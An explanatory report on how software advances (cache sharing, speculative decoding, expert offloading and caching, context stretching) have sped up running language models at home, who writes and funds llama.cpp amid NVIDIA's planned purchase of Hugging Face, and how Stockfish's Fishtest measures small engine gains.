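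Home users gain even less from paged memory, the idea behind vLLM. Servers used to reserve enough cache for the longest answer each user might get, and the Berkeley group that wrote vLLM found that only 20% to 38% of that memory held token data. Their method, published in 2023, assigns the cache in small blocks as a conversation grows and keeps a table of where the blocks are, much as an operating system does with ordinary memory. It lets a server handle two to four times as many requests. Someone running one conversation on one graphics card wastes little memory this way, so there is little to recover.

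Changes to the model itself have done far more for small machines. In the original design, every attention head stores its own keys and values. Noam Shazeer of Google proposed in 2019 that all heads share one set, and in May 2023 another Google group proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which small groups of heads share. The saving is easy to work out for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that many people run at home. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*, it has 40 layers, with 16 query heads but only 2 sets of keys and values, and 256 numbers per head. With a separate set for every head, at two bytes a number, the cache would need

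2 (key and value) × 40 layers × 16 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 655,360 bytes per token

or 10 GiB for a conversation of 16,384 tokens. Sharing cuts that to 1.25 GiB. Only 10 of the 40 layers use this kind of attention, which brings it down to 320 MiB. The other 30 use a design from MIT and NVIDIA (2024) that keeps a small state of fixed size.

DeepSeek introduced another method, latent attention, in May 2024. It stores one compressed list of numbers per token and computes the keys and values from that list when needed. In DeepSeek-V2, each layer stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 32,768 for ordinary attention with the same heads.

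A laboratory has to build these savings in before it trains the model, so volunteers can't add them afterwards. They instead write the code that lets llama.cpp run each new design, as pwilkin did for Kimi K3.

### Drafting with a small model

A program normally writes only one token per pass over the weights, but it can check several in one pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Google researchers published the method in November 2022, and a DeepMind group published essentially the same one in February 2023.

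The clever part is that the output has exactly the same statistics as the large model's own. Let q(x) be the probability that the small model gives to a token x, and p(x) the probability that the large one gives. If the small model drafts x, the program keeps it with probability

min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x))

If the program rejects the drafted token x, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small one does, in proportion to the difference. Suppose the small model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large one gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The small model drafts "cat" 60% of the time, and the program keeps half of those drafts, so "cat" comes out 30% of the time. The program keeps every drafted "dog" and replaces every rejected "cat" with "dog", so "dog" comes out 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. Both figures match the large model's probabilities.

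If the program drafts four tokens and keeps each with probability 0.8, one pass of the large model yields on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4 tokens

Drafting takes some time, but the two groups still reported speeds two to three times normal. Laboratories now often train a drafting part into the model itself. Unsloth, a vendor that includes this part in its *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF* files for home use, puts the gain at about 1.5 to 2 times.

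Drafting should help less when a mixture-of-experts model doesn't fit on the graphics card. Each token may need different experts, so checking five tokens can require fetching nearly five times as many experts from ordinary memory as checking one.

### Experts in ordinary memory

Mixture-of-experts models go back to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. Shazeer and colleagues at Google made the idea work for large language models in 2017. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral, the first open mixture-of-experts model to become popular with home users.

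llama.cpp could already split a model between a card and ordinary memory by then. In May 2023 a volunteer, JohannesGaessler, had written the code that puts a chosen number of layers on an NVIDIA card. But splitting by layers is wasteful for these models, because the experts take up most of the space and the program reads few of them. It is better to put everything else on the card and leave only experts in RAM.

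When an expert is in RAM, a program can either copy its weights to the graphics card across the PCIe bus, which connects the card to the rest of the computer, or do the arithmetic on the ordinary processor and send only the result to the card. Chen, Xie and colleagues credit the second method to Fiddler, a University of Washington project from February 2024. The reason they give for it is that a PCIe 4.0 connection carries 32 GB a second, while the memory of a server with two Intel Xeon processors can deliver 440 GB a second.

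The Tsinghua group's measurements also show that llama.cpp, built by volunteers, spent less time starting kernels than Fiddler did. The processor has to launch each kernel on the card. When running DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, Fiddler started more than 7,000 kernels per token at 16 microseconds each. llama.cpp started about 3,000 at 5 microseconds each, which still took up 21% of the card's time. KTransformers removed nearly all of this overhead by recording the whole sequence of launches once and replaying it. This and its other improvements let it generate tokens 1.25 to 4.09 times as fast as existing systems. Letting some experts finish one layer late can make it up to 45% faster still, but slightly changes the model's answers.

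These tests used server processors, and Chen and colleagues include people from a start-up, Approaching.AI, so this is hardly hobbyist work. But it has spread to SGLang, which adopted the kernels in October 2025 (LMSYS, *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels*, 2025). llama.cpp has a simpler option that keeps the experts of a chosen number of layers in RAM. jacekpoplawski's *llama-bench* (2025) added this option to the project's speed-testing tool in September 2025, after pwilkin and another developer had reviewed the change.

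### A 35-billion-weight model on a 12 GB card

Bartlett (2026), in *llama.cpp's MoE Cache on a 3060*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a computer with a 12 GB RTX 3060, a four-core processor from 2017 and slow DDR4-2133 RAM. The 4-bit file is 22 GB, so almost half of it does not fit in the graphics card's memory.

Each layer has 256 experts, of which the model picks 8 per token, plus one that it always uses. An expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 512 weights, going by the diagram in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*:

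3 × 2,048 × 512 = 3.1 million weights, or about 1.9 MB at 4.9 bits each

The model's 10,240 experts (256 in each of 40 layers) take 19.6 GB. Everything else takes roughly 2.4 GB, and the card has to read nearly all of that for every token. Bartlett's best set-up without a cache keeps the experts of 24 layers in RAM and those of the other 16 on the card. The rates in the table are the card's rated memory speed and the speed at which the processor could get through experts in RAM, as found by llama.cpp's tuning script.

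| Read for each token | Where it is | Amount | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, always-used experts, output table | Card | about 2 GB | 360 GB/s | 5.6 ms |
| 8 experts in each of 16 layers | Card | 0.24 GB | 360 GB/s | 0.7 ms |
| 8 experts in each of 24 layers | RAM | 0.37 GB | 27 GB/s | 13.6 ms |

That adds up to 19.9 milliseconds a token, or at most 50 tokens a second. Bartlett measured 37.5 tokens a second, which is a normal shortfall. The experts in RAM make up about 14% of the bytes but take about two thirds of the time.

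The measurements also confirm that the processor computes the experts kept in RAM. When Bartlett moved three more layers' experts there, each token took 2.3 ms longer, or 0.8 ms per layer. Computing a layer's eight experts on the processor should take 0.6 ms, while copying them over this computer's PCIe connection, at the 8.6 GB a second the script measured, would take 1.8 ms.

In October 2026 llama.cpp gained a cache that keeps recently used experts in the card's spare memory. The card can use a cached expert at once, but llama.cpp must copy any other expert a token needs across PCIe. Bartlett published a test plan and predictions before building anything, then ran each set-up three times.

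| Set-up | Layers with experts in RAM | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| No cache, best fit | 24 | 37.5 |
| No cache, room left for one | 27 | 34.5 |
| 1.9 GB cache | 27 | 39.4 |
| 2.5 GB cache, 80% of misses on the processor | 27 | 55.7 |

The cache alone was only 5% faster than the best set-up without one, because a miss takes three times as long as leaving that expert to the processor. If the cache had never helped, copying the experts for 27 layers would have taken 48 ms per token, but each token took only 25 ms. The cache must therefore have held the needed expert at least 47% of the time, though it had room for only 15% of the experts in those layers.

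A second change, in November, fixed this by sending a share of the misses to the processor while the card fetches the rest. For both to finish together, the processor's share should match its speed:

25.2 ÷ (25.2 + 8.0) = 76%

The script gives speeds in GiB a second. It recommended 80%, and with that share and a slightly larger cache the model ran at 55.7 tokens a second, 1.48 times the best result without a cache. Bartlett had predicted 1.1 to 1.3 times. This set-up was added after the first results were in, because the tuning script had crashed on a nearly full card, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. But the gain fits what other owners reported in the discussion of the change, which was 1.78 times on an RTX 3070, 1.53 on a 2080 Ti and 1.38 on a 5060 Ti.

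Artyom Eliseev and Denis Mazur published an expert cache for Mixtral in December 2023, and academic groups have improved the technique since. Volunteers didn't invent it, but they built their own versions before llama.cpp had one. *Overall Architecture*, the documentation for a modified copy of llama.cpp, was online by late May 2026 and describes a cache that swaps experts after each request. TokenFeed, a news-summary site, reports that another modified copy ran a 122-billion-weight model on an RTX 4090 at 22.7 tokens a second, compared with 17.9 with ordinary offloading.

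Better rules for which experts to keep in the cache could still help. *SpecMD*, from Apple, finds that models don't use experts in the pattern that "keep the most recent" assumes. With its own rule and a 0.6 GB cache, the needed expert was already in the cache 88% of the time, though on a much smaller model.

Recent academic work tries to reduce the time that the processor and the card spend waiting. Zhong, Wang and Chen (2026), in *APTO*, measured a system with a fixed split and found the card idle for 94% of the time that the experts took. Their own program puts a layer's experts in a queue, and the card takes work from one end and the processor from the other, so neither has to wait for a plan. It generated tokens 1.52 times as fast as the alternatives on average, and 3.45 times as fast when other programs were keeping the processor busy. The processor is often busy on a home computer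 running a coding agent, which may start compiling code at any moment. The Shanghai group built its program on llama.cpp. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes a similar scheduler built on KTransformers.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, run the largest open models at their original precision, rather than compressing them, on two server processors and consumer graphics cards. They report that their system reads a 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds, a task that used to be very slow on such machines.

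### Stretching the context

Most open models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its key and query. At position m, pair number i turns by the angle m × θᵢ, where

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

Here d is how many numbers a key has, and b is normally 10,000. The first pair turns fast, which lets the model distinguish neighbouring tokens. The last turns very slowly and indicates roughly where a token is in the whole text. Meta trained the first LLaMA models on 2,048 tokens at a time, so beyond that the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output becomes incoherent.

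In June 2023 a hobbyist called kaiokendev tried dividing every position by a constant, which fits a longer text into the range of positions the model was trained on. Meta researchers published the same idea within days. The division also slows the fast-rotating pairs, which blurs the difference between neighbouring tokens.

At the end of that month a user called bloc97 posted a neater solution on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. To stretch the context s times, leave the positions alone and change b:

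new b = b × s^(d/(d−2))

The first pair has i = 0, so its θ is 1 whatever b is, and neighbours stay as distinct as before. The last pair has i = d/2 − 1, and the new b divides its θ by exactly s. In a text s times longer, this slowest pair therefore turns through the same range of angles as in training. LLaMA keys have 128 numbers per head, so a fourfold stretch means changing b from 10,000 to about 40,900, which takes a line or two of code and no training.

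bloc97, whose name is Bowen Peng, then wrote the YaRN paper with three others, from the open-source group Nous Research, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. It appeared in August 2023. YaRN leaves the fast pairs alone, fully stretches the slow ones, blends the two in between, and adds a short round of training for best results. Laboratories adopted it. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* gives that model's context as 262,000 tokens, which YaRN extends to 1.01 million. YaRN doesn't make the cache any smaller, however. Even with Qwen's economical design, a million tokens would need about 21 GB.

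### Who did what

| Technique | Originator | Date | Size of the saving | What hobbyists added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned kernels | Old practice; Goto's are the best known | Early 2000s | Several times faster | Many of llama.cpp's kernels |
| FlashAttention | Academics (Stanford) | May 2022 | No stored table of scores | Versions for home machines |
| Paged cache (vLLM) | Academics (Berkeley) | 2023 | 2–4 times the requests per server | Little |
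| Speculative decoding | Laboratories (Google, DeepMind) | November 2022, February 2023 | 2–3 times faster | Testing which small models draft well |
| Shared keys and values | Laboratory (Google) | 2019, May 2023 | Cache 8 times smaller in Qwen3.6 | Support for new models |
| Latent attention | Laboratory (DeepSeek) | May 2024 | Cache 57 times smaller in DeepSeek-V2 | Support for new models |
| Mixture of experts | Academics, then Google | 1991, 2017 | About a tenth of the weights read in Qwen3.6 | Offloading tools |
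| Computing experts on the processor | Academics (Fiddler) | February 2024 | A third of the cost of copying, on Bartlett's computer | Simple options and guides |
| Expert cache | Eliseev and Mazur | December 2023 | 1.05 times faster alone, 1.48 tuned | Early versions, home tests |
| Stretching the context by changing b | Probably hobbyist (bloc97) | June 2023 | Several times the context, without training | The idea itself |

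### Better software, better models or better chips?

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford and Together AI, is the best attempt to separate the gains from better models and better chips. The researchers ran a large set of real questions on each year's best local model and local chip, then divided the share of acceptable answers by the power the chip drew. This ratio rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute to a 3.1-fold gain from models multiplied by a 1.7-fold gain from chips.

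The 2023 pair, Mixtral on a Quadro RTX 6000, answered 23.2% of the questions acceptably. The 2025 pair, gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max, answered 71.3%, or 3.1 times as many. Dividing each percentage by the pair's score per watt gives a power draw of 293 watts for the old pair and 171 for the new, a ratio of 1.7. The chips' share of the improvement is therefore just this fall in power. Score per watt doesn't account for time, so a program that doubled a model's speed at the same power draw would not change it.

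Saad-Falcon and colleagues found an 18-fold improvement in energy per answer, a measure that includes time. Models contributed a factor of about 3 and chips a factor of 5.9. The chip figure is probably too high, because the Quadro dates from 2018 and by 2023 home users could already buy the much faster RTX 4090.

Neither split gives software a share, because the study ran everything in vLLM. As a check, the researchers also ran four models on the M4 Max in SGLang and llama.cpp. The score per watt changed by 3% to 12%, and llama.cpp did best on all four. These differences don't show how much software has contributed, because the test compared three mature programs that had already borrowed most of one another's techniques. It didn't compare them with the software of early 2023.

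Some of software's contribution is counted in the other two shares. A better kernel, for example, makes the chip appear better. In a summary of the study, Saad-Falcon and colleagues list kernels, quantization and types of attention among the parts of the chips' share that they still want to separate. On an iPhone 16 Pro, quantization alone, from 16 to 4 bits, cut the time for one answer from 92.5 to 36.8 seconds, while accuracy fell from 42.5% to 38%.

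No later study seems to measure software's share separately. The closest evidence comes from tests that change only the software, such as the gains of 1.48 times reported by Bartlett and 1.52 times by Zhong and colleagues. These gains are useful, but they are smaller than what better models brought in two years, and they help only people whose model doesn't fit on the card. They are also limited, because even with every expert on the card, the RTX 3060 would have to read about 2.6 GB per token, which caps it at roughly 140 tokens a second without drafting.

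However, software improvements reach people faster than better chips, which people have to buy first. About two months after the first version of the cache came out, the owner of a 3060 could get Bartlett's speed-up by updating a free program.

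## Who writes and pays for llama.cpp?

Updates to llama.cpp are free, but people have to write, check and maintain the code. In the spring of 2023, hardly any of them were paid for this work. By late 2026, Hugging Face employed the core developers, and NVIDIA had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

### From one evening's work to a payroll

Meta's own program for running LLaMA relied on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on its graphics cards, so users needed an expensive card. Georgi Gerganov had already written ggml, a small library for running neural networks on ordinary processors, and had used it for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. In March 2023 he used ggml to write llama.cpp, which ran a 4-bit LLaMA on a MacBook. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, quotes the original instructions, in which Gerganov said the program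 was "hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked. Willison got the 7-billion-weight model running on a laptop one night and the 13-billion-weight model the next morning.

Rickard, in *Lessons from llama.cpp*, gives several reasons why people gathered around this program rather than Meta's code or one of the big AI frameworks. It used only the ordinary processor at first, so there was little code to learn. Developers could easily build its C++ code into their own applications, as the makers of the popular Ollama did. It ran only one family of models, which made tuning easier. It also had its own file format that no other program read, so every converted model on the web gave people another reason to use llama.cpp. These are one commentator's impressions, but they would explain why so many volunteers' improvements went into one project.

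In June 2023 Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, with backing from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross through their AI Grant programme. Lee and colleagues describe the deal as a "simple agreement for future equity", under which an investor pays now and receives shares when the company next raises money. Early investors usually want a maximum share price or a discount in return for the risk. The terms here were very generous to the company, with neither of these and only a protection against later investors getting better terms. The funding gave the developers time, but the company had no clear way to earn money.

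Meanwhile, Hugging Face was hiring volunteer contributors. Xuan-Son Nguyen, one of the core developers, describes in a Hugging Face post (2026) finding llama.cpp in early 2023 as a final-year student who couldn't afford the hardware for large models. Nguyen ran LLaMA on a laptop, built a web page for chatting with it, and began contributing code late that year. Hugging Face's chief technology officer got in touch in mid-2024, and Nguyen joined the company that August. Since then Nguyen has rebuilt llama.cpp's support for images and other kinds of input and added models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 4.

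The rest of the core team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. According to the company's announcement, *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), the team still works full-time on llama.cpp and makes the technical decisions, while Hugging Face provides "long-term sustainable resources". The announcement does not give a price. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 2023 contract made the deal easier, because investors with such contracts are in a weak position when a buyer pays mainly to hire the team. That is plausible, but they infer it from the type of contract, not from the terms of this deal.

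Hugging Face hosts open models for free and makes its money by selling companies private or managed versions of its service. Its yearly revenue was reportedly about $70 million in 2023. Free programs that make downloaded models useful bring people to the site, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for such programs.

On November 13, 2026, the team announced the first version it considers stable in ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026). The main version number will change whenever an update breaks applications built on the program, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026). The team says llama.cpp can run more than 150 variants of model design and that NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm, Arm, IBM and Intel provide hardware support. Hugging Face's services supply some of the computers that test each change.

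### Counting 7,681 changes

Most people who want to change llama.cpp open a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and may merge into the program. Lee and colleagues collected the 7,681 pull requests that maintainers merged between March 2023 and March 2026, and recorded which files each one changed. A file's location usually shows what its code is for, such as one kind of chip, one model, the conversion tools or the server. Some pull requests belong in several categories. Until June 2024 the project kept hardware and model code together, so the researchers classified some older pull requests by their titles. For example, they counted a pull request as model support if its title named a model.

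Individual contributors' share of the changes merged into llama.cpp fell from about 65% in the earliest quarters to about 30% by 2026. The combined share of the core team and company employees grew by the same amount.

The fall in individuals' share from 65% to 30% doesn't necessarily mean they contributed less. If the project was merging about 2.2 times as many changes per quarter by 2026 (65 ÷ 30), individuals would have contributed as many as before. The change in shares mostly shows that paid developers arrived, and it is weak evidence about whether volunteers left.

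### What the chip makers want

llama.cpp had 17 backends in March 2026. A backend is the code that lets the program use one kind of chip. Lee and colleagues compared the number of merged changes to each maker's backend with its share of downloads from the project's release page:

| Maker | Backend | Merged changes | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | CUDA | about 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple | Metal | about 420 | 8.7% |
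| Intel | SYCL | about 280 | 4.5% |
| Huawei | CANN | about 130 | 6.3% |

AMD's files accounted for 5.5% of downloads and Qualcomm's for 0.5%, with fewer changes than Huawei's. Download figures are only a rough guide to use, because many people get llama.cpp inside another application, such as Ollama or LM Studio.

NVIDIA earns 80% to 90% of the revenue from AI chips in data centres, and AMD and Intel earn very little. Home computers are more varied, and many have Intel processors, AMD graphics or Apple chips. Their owners won't buy a new machine just to run a language model. Intel can hardly persuade every developer of a chat application to support its graphics cards, but if its engineers add that support to llama.cpp, every application built on llama.cpp can use the cards. The best explanation for why a company pays people to work on a free program it doesn't own is that the work helps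 it sell chips.

The CUDA backend, which supports NVIDIA cards, has by far the most changes of any backend, but NVIDIA's own engineers made only a minority of them. The core team did most of the maintenance, and the most active individual was the researcher from Karlsruhe who contributes in a private capacity. NVIDIA evidently didn't need to pay for this work because so many developers own its cards.

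AMD and Moore Threads, a Chinese graphics card maker, reuse the same code with little extra work. They supply short files that replace each CUDA instruction with their own equivalent when someone builds the program. An improvement that the Karlsruhe researcher makes for NVIDIA cards can therefore speed up AMD cards too.

NVIDIA has put more effort into Vulkan, an open standard that lets one program use graphics cards from any maker. Its engineers made almost none of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan backend before the last quarter of 2024, but about half of them by 2026. Lee and colleagues see this as an attempt to steer an open alternative towards NVIDIA's products. They cite a change that uses matrix instructions found only in NVIDIA's drivers. Another leading contributor responded by asking whether a version for all makers' cards could follow.

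One example is weak evidence for that motive. Lee and colleagues don't say how many of NVIDIA's Vulkan changes help only NVIDIA's cards, and a bug fix or a faster general routine would help everyone. Code that only NVIDIA cards can use doesn't make an AMD card slower. It could still do harm if maintainers spent time on it instead of on code for other cards, but the researchers didn't measure that.

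### Who makes new models run?

By March 2026 llama.cpp supported 104 families of models. It could run 36 designs from Chinese companies, 20 from academic institutions and 18 from large American technology companies. Chinese companies added nine in the last quarter of 2025 and seven more in the first quarter of 2026.

Few of the companies that trained these models wrote the code that runs them. Lee and colleagues found that, across the 69 model families with at least five merged changes, the median number of changes from the model's owner was zero. Owners made 6.7% of all model-support changes, the core team made 34.4%, and people of unknown affiliation made 30.2%. If these groups don't overlap, everyone else made about 29%, including Hugging Face employees working on another company's model.

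Only seven owners contributed anything, and most had a particular reason to. IBM has an engineer in the core organisation who works on IBM's Granite models and mainframes. Liquid AI makes very small models for phones and laptops and recommends llama.cpp to its users. Companies that sell access to their models through their own servers gain much less when someone runs a model at home.

Lee and colleagues mistakenly compare a median of zero changes for model owners with a median of 40 for hardware vendors. The 40 includes changes by anyone to a chip's backend, while the zero includes only changes by a model's owner. When both count changes by anyone, the medians are 40 per backend and five per model family. Even that comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, since developers can keep tuning a backend for years, while a model may need no more work once it runs correctly. The abstract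 also lists model owners among those who bear the cost of making models run, which contradicts the paper's figures.

Model companies can also help without writing code. According to Nguyen, before a typical launch the model company, Hugging Face and the llama.cpp team set up private channels and sign confidentiality agreements, and the developers then prepare support for the unreleased model. A list of merged changes doesn't show the company's part in this. Giving developers early access to a model's design may help home users more than a pull request from the company a month after the launch.

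This help doesn't always extend to the whole release. After Google published its Gemma 4 models, it released small drafting models that make them faster by speculative decoding. point.free's blog post *Open weights are not open source* describes an attempt to quantize one. The standard version of llama.cpp failed to convert it, so the author had to find an unmerged branch of ik_llama.cpp, ikawrakow's separate version of the program. The importance-matrix tool crashed on that branch, and the 4-bit files made without it were noticeably worse. At the time, Hugging Face had about four quantized copies of the drafting models, one of them the author's.

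The chip makers' money therefore goes mostly to kernels. Model support, which determines how soon a new open model can run on home computers, depends on Hugging Face's employees and on people whose employers are unknown. Model support probably matters more for how quickly new abilities spread, because a model can't run until llama.cpp supports its design, whereas a slow kernel only delays the answer by seconds or minutes.

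### What the counts leave out

Counting merged pull requests is a poor way to measure the value of contributions. The change that introduced the K-quants counts as one, and so does a corrected spelling mistake. The count leaves out Gerganov's original program, because there was nothing to merge it into. It also leaves out code reviews, bug reports, and the work that ikawrakow and others do in separate versions such as ik_llama.cpp, even if thousands of people use those versions.

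The affiliations are also an imperfect guide to who is a hobbyist. Some paid engineers name no employer, and someone who works for a bank and writes kernels in their spare time may appear under the bank's name. Lee and colleagues checked conflicting evidence about an author by hand, which must have caught some of these errors, but they couldn't ask in all 7,681 cases whether anyone was paying for the work.

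Timing causes another error, because a GitHub profile gives a person's present employer, and membership of the core organisation may date from long after someone's first contribution. The code Nguyen wrote as a student in 2023 therefore probably counts as the core team's. Most of the core team's own changes from that spring were presumably unpaid as well, since ggml.ai didn't exist before June 2023. Correcting for both would raise the early share of hobbyists well above 65%. Counting employees who didn't disclose their employer would lower it, but few companies had a reason to assign engineers to a project only a few weeks old.

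Hobbyists therefore almost certainly wrote most of llama.cpp in its first months, and probably made fewer than half of the changes by 2026. How much this matters depends on the value of the early work. The file format, the decision to start with ordinary processors, and the first 4-bit kernels date from the spring and summer of 2023, and the paid developers who came later built on them. Companies had little reason to pay for an Intel backend before llama.cpp was popular.

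Counting merged changes is also becoming a worse way to measure effort. The llama.cpp team said in November 2026 that it was using language models in development, and volunteers have the same tools, so a pull request that would have taken a weekend in 2023 may take an hour in 2026.

### How vLLM compares

vLLM makes a useful comparison because the companies that use it have money. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers 33,228 pull requests to vLLM and its rival SGLang up to June 2026, over 41 months for vLLM and 30 for SGLang. That is about 470 a month for each project. llama.cpp merged about 210 a month over its first three years. The gap is partly an artefact, since Lee and colleagues counted only merged pull requests and the other figure may include rejected ones. Both server projects also use AI coding tools heavily.

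Nobody seems to have sorted vLLM's contributors by employer as Lee and colleagues did for llama.cpp, so the two projects' shares of volunteers can't be compared directly. But model companies seem more involved in server programs like vLLM than in llama.cpp. Moonshot helped get Kimi K3 running on the server programs from the first day, while home users had to wait for pwilkin's code. Companies that want to sell access to a model need it to run well on servers, so they pay for that work.

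Most smaller projects have no such backers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) lists 200 programs and services for running language models. Of these, 121 are software that people install themselves, and 43 of those, more than a third, had received no changes to their main code in six months. The paper attributes this to upkeep that "quickly outpaces individual developer capacity". It doesn't show that individuals ran the abandoned projects, and some may have been dropped because llama.cpp or vLLM was better. But the explanation fits what happened at llama.cpp, where new model designs arrive every few weeks and each one can break something.

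### Have companies taken control?

Lee and colleagues think that companies increasingly control how people run models at home, even though the code is open. Hugging Face employees wrote the script that converts models to llama.cpp's format and the feature that downloads them directly from Hugging Face. A new user who follows the instructions ends up on Hugging Face's site, with files that follow its conventions. Its staff also decide which changes to merge and which new models to support first. The researchers say Hugging Face is approaching what the sociologist Michel Callon called an "obligatory passage point", a position that everyone else has to go through.

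Some users share this worry. One commenter on the February announcement listed other open-source projects that had gone badly after a company took them over, and another joked that future versions would require a Hugging Face login to quantize a model.

The opposite view is that companies are paying for something everyone can use. llama.cpp's licence lets anyone copy, change and sell it, and nobody can withdraw that permission for code already published. Gerganov can work on it full-time, and owners of AMD and Intel hardware get kernels that volunteers alone might never have written. Willison is optimistic because Hugging Face has taken good care of Transformers, a library most language model developers rely on.

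The two views are largely compatible. Companies control more of the decisions than they did in 2023, and users have so far got better software as a result. Lee and colleagues worry mainly about what a company could do with that control later. By the time they published their paper in August 2026, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA to avoid depending on one powerful investor. Its earlier backers included Google, Amazon, NVIDIA, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, all of which wanted a site that none of their rivals controlled.

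That protection may soon disappear. On September 3, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that NVIDIA would buy the whole company for $12.93 billion. He promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and keep supporting other makers' chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks Hugging Face probably needed a richer owner to grow, but the article also raises the possibility that NVIDIA will steer developers towards its own products.

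The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. NVIDIA expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, published on a Chinese financial news site. The department is also reviewing NVIDIA's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. That purchase raised the same concern about whether everyone would keep equal access.

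If the deal goes through, NVIDIA, which makes the most popular graphics cards, will pay the people who decide what goes into llama.cpp, including the code for AMD's and Intel's cards. NVIDIA could then favour its own products without removing anything, by assigning fewer people to review its rivals' changes, and outsiders would find that hard to prove.

Lee and colleagues propose public funding for maintenance, a Federal Trade Commission investigation into how dependent local AI is on a few formats and sites, and a rule requiring large open models to come with conversion scripts and tested code for at least one chip platform other than CUDA. Public funding looks the most practical. The rule would be hard to enforce against Chinese companies, which publish more of the new designs than anyone else.

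The licence offers a more immediate safeguard, because if NVIDIA neglected other makers' chips, developers could copy llama.cpp and develop the copy separately, as ikawrakow has already done for different reasons. People would then have to add every new model to the copy, which volunteers struggle to keep up with and model owners mostly don't do. But AMD, Intel and Qualcomm could afford to pay for this work and would have a strong commercial reason to.

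## What do chess engines show about volunteers and better software?

At llama.cpp, volunteers wrote most of the early code, and paid developers later took over much of the work. By contrast, the strongest chess engines, the programs that choose chess moves, were mostly commercial products such as Fritz, Rybka and Houdini until the early 2010s. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, won its first title in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2014 and has won every season since the middle of 2020.

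Chess is also one of the few fields where people can measure the gains from better software. Every engine has a rating, and old engines still work, so anyone can run a match between a program from 2005 and one from 2020 on the same machine.

### How Stockfish takes changes from strangers

Stockfish dates from 2008, when Marco Costalba made his own version of Glaurung, an open-source engine by Tord Romstad. Like most engines, it has two main parts. The search works through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those and so on, and skips lines that can't affect the choice. The evaluation scores the position at the end of each line. Each position the search visits is a node.

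Someone might propose that the engine give up on a certain kind of move sooner, or value a knight slightly more. Many such changes make the engine worse, and a good one may add only a point or two to its rating, too little to notice by watching it play. The only way to tell whether a change helps is to play a huge number of games between the old version and the new one.

In 2013 Gary Linscott wrote Fishtest, a system for doing this. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it follows the model of SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to look for radio signals from other civilisations. A volunteer installs a small program that downloads the source code of both versions, compiles them, plays a batch of games in the background and uploads the results, according to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*.

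One participant in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, a forum thread from the launch, thought the social effect would matter most. Volunteers could see on a public list how many games their computers had played, and developers could watch one another's ideas pass or fail. Robert Houdart, who wrote the rival engine Houdini, was sceptical in the same thread. He pointed out that anyone could buy a couple of cheap servers and play 100,000 games a day, and predicted that fine-tuning "will not yield a lot of Elo" unless somebody had bright ideas.

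### How many games does a 2-point gain take?

Elo is the rating scale that chess players and engines use. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, starts from its basic formula, which gives the share of the points that player A should score against player B:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

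A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A player rated 100 points higher should score 64%. An engine rated 2 points higher should score 50.288%, or about 503 points in 1,000 games instead of 500.

Luck easily hides a difference that small. Suppose half the games are draws and the engines win the rest about equally often. The result of one game then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.25) = 0.354 points, and the average over N games has a standard error of 0.354 ÷ √N. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors. For the margin to shrink to the size of the gain,

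1.96 × 0.354 ÷ √N = 0.00288, so N ≈ 58,000 games

A real test gives almost the same answer. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game match with a margin of error of 2.1 points either way.

Even 58,000 games aren't enough for a reliable decision, because the measured gain from a change truly worth 2 points would fall below the margin half the time. A fixed-length test needs about 163,000 games to accept such a change 95% of the time and a worthless one only 5% of the time.

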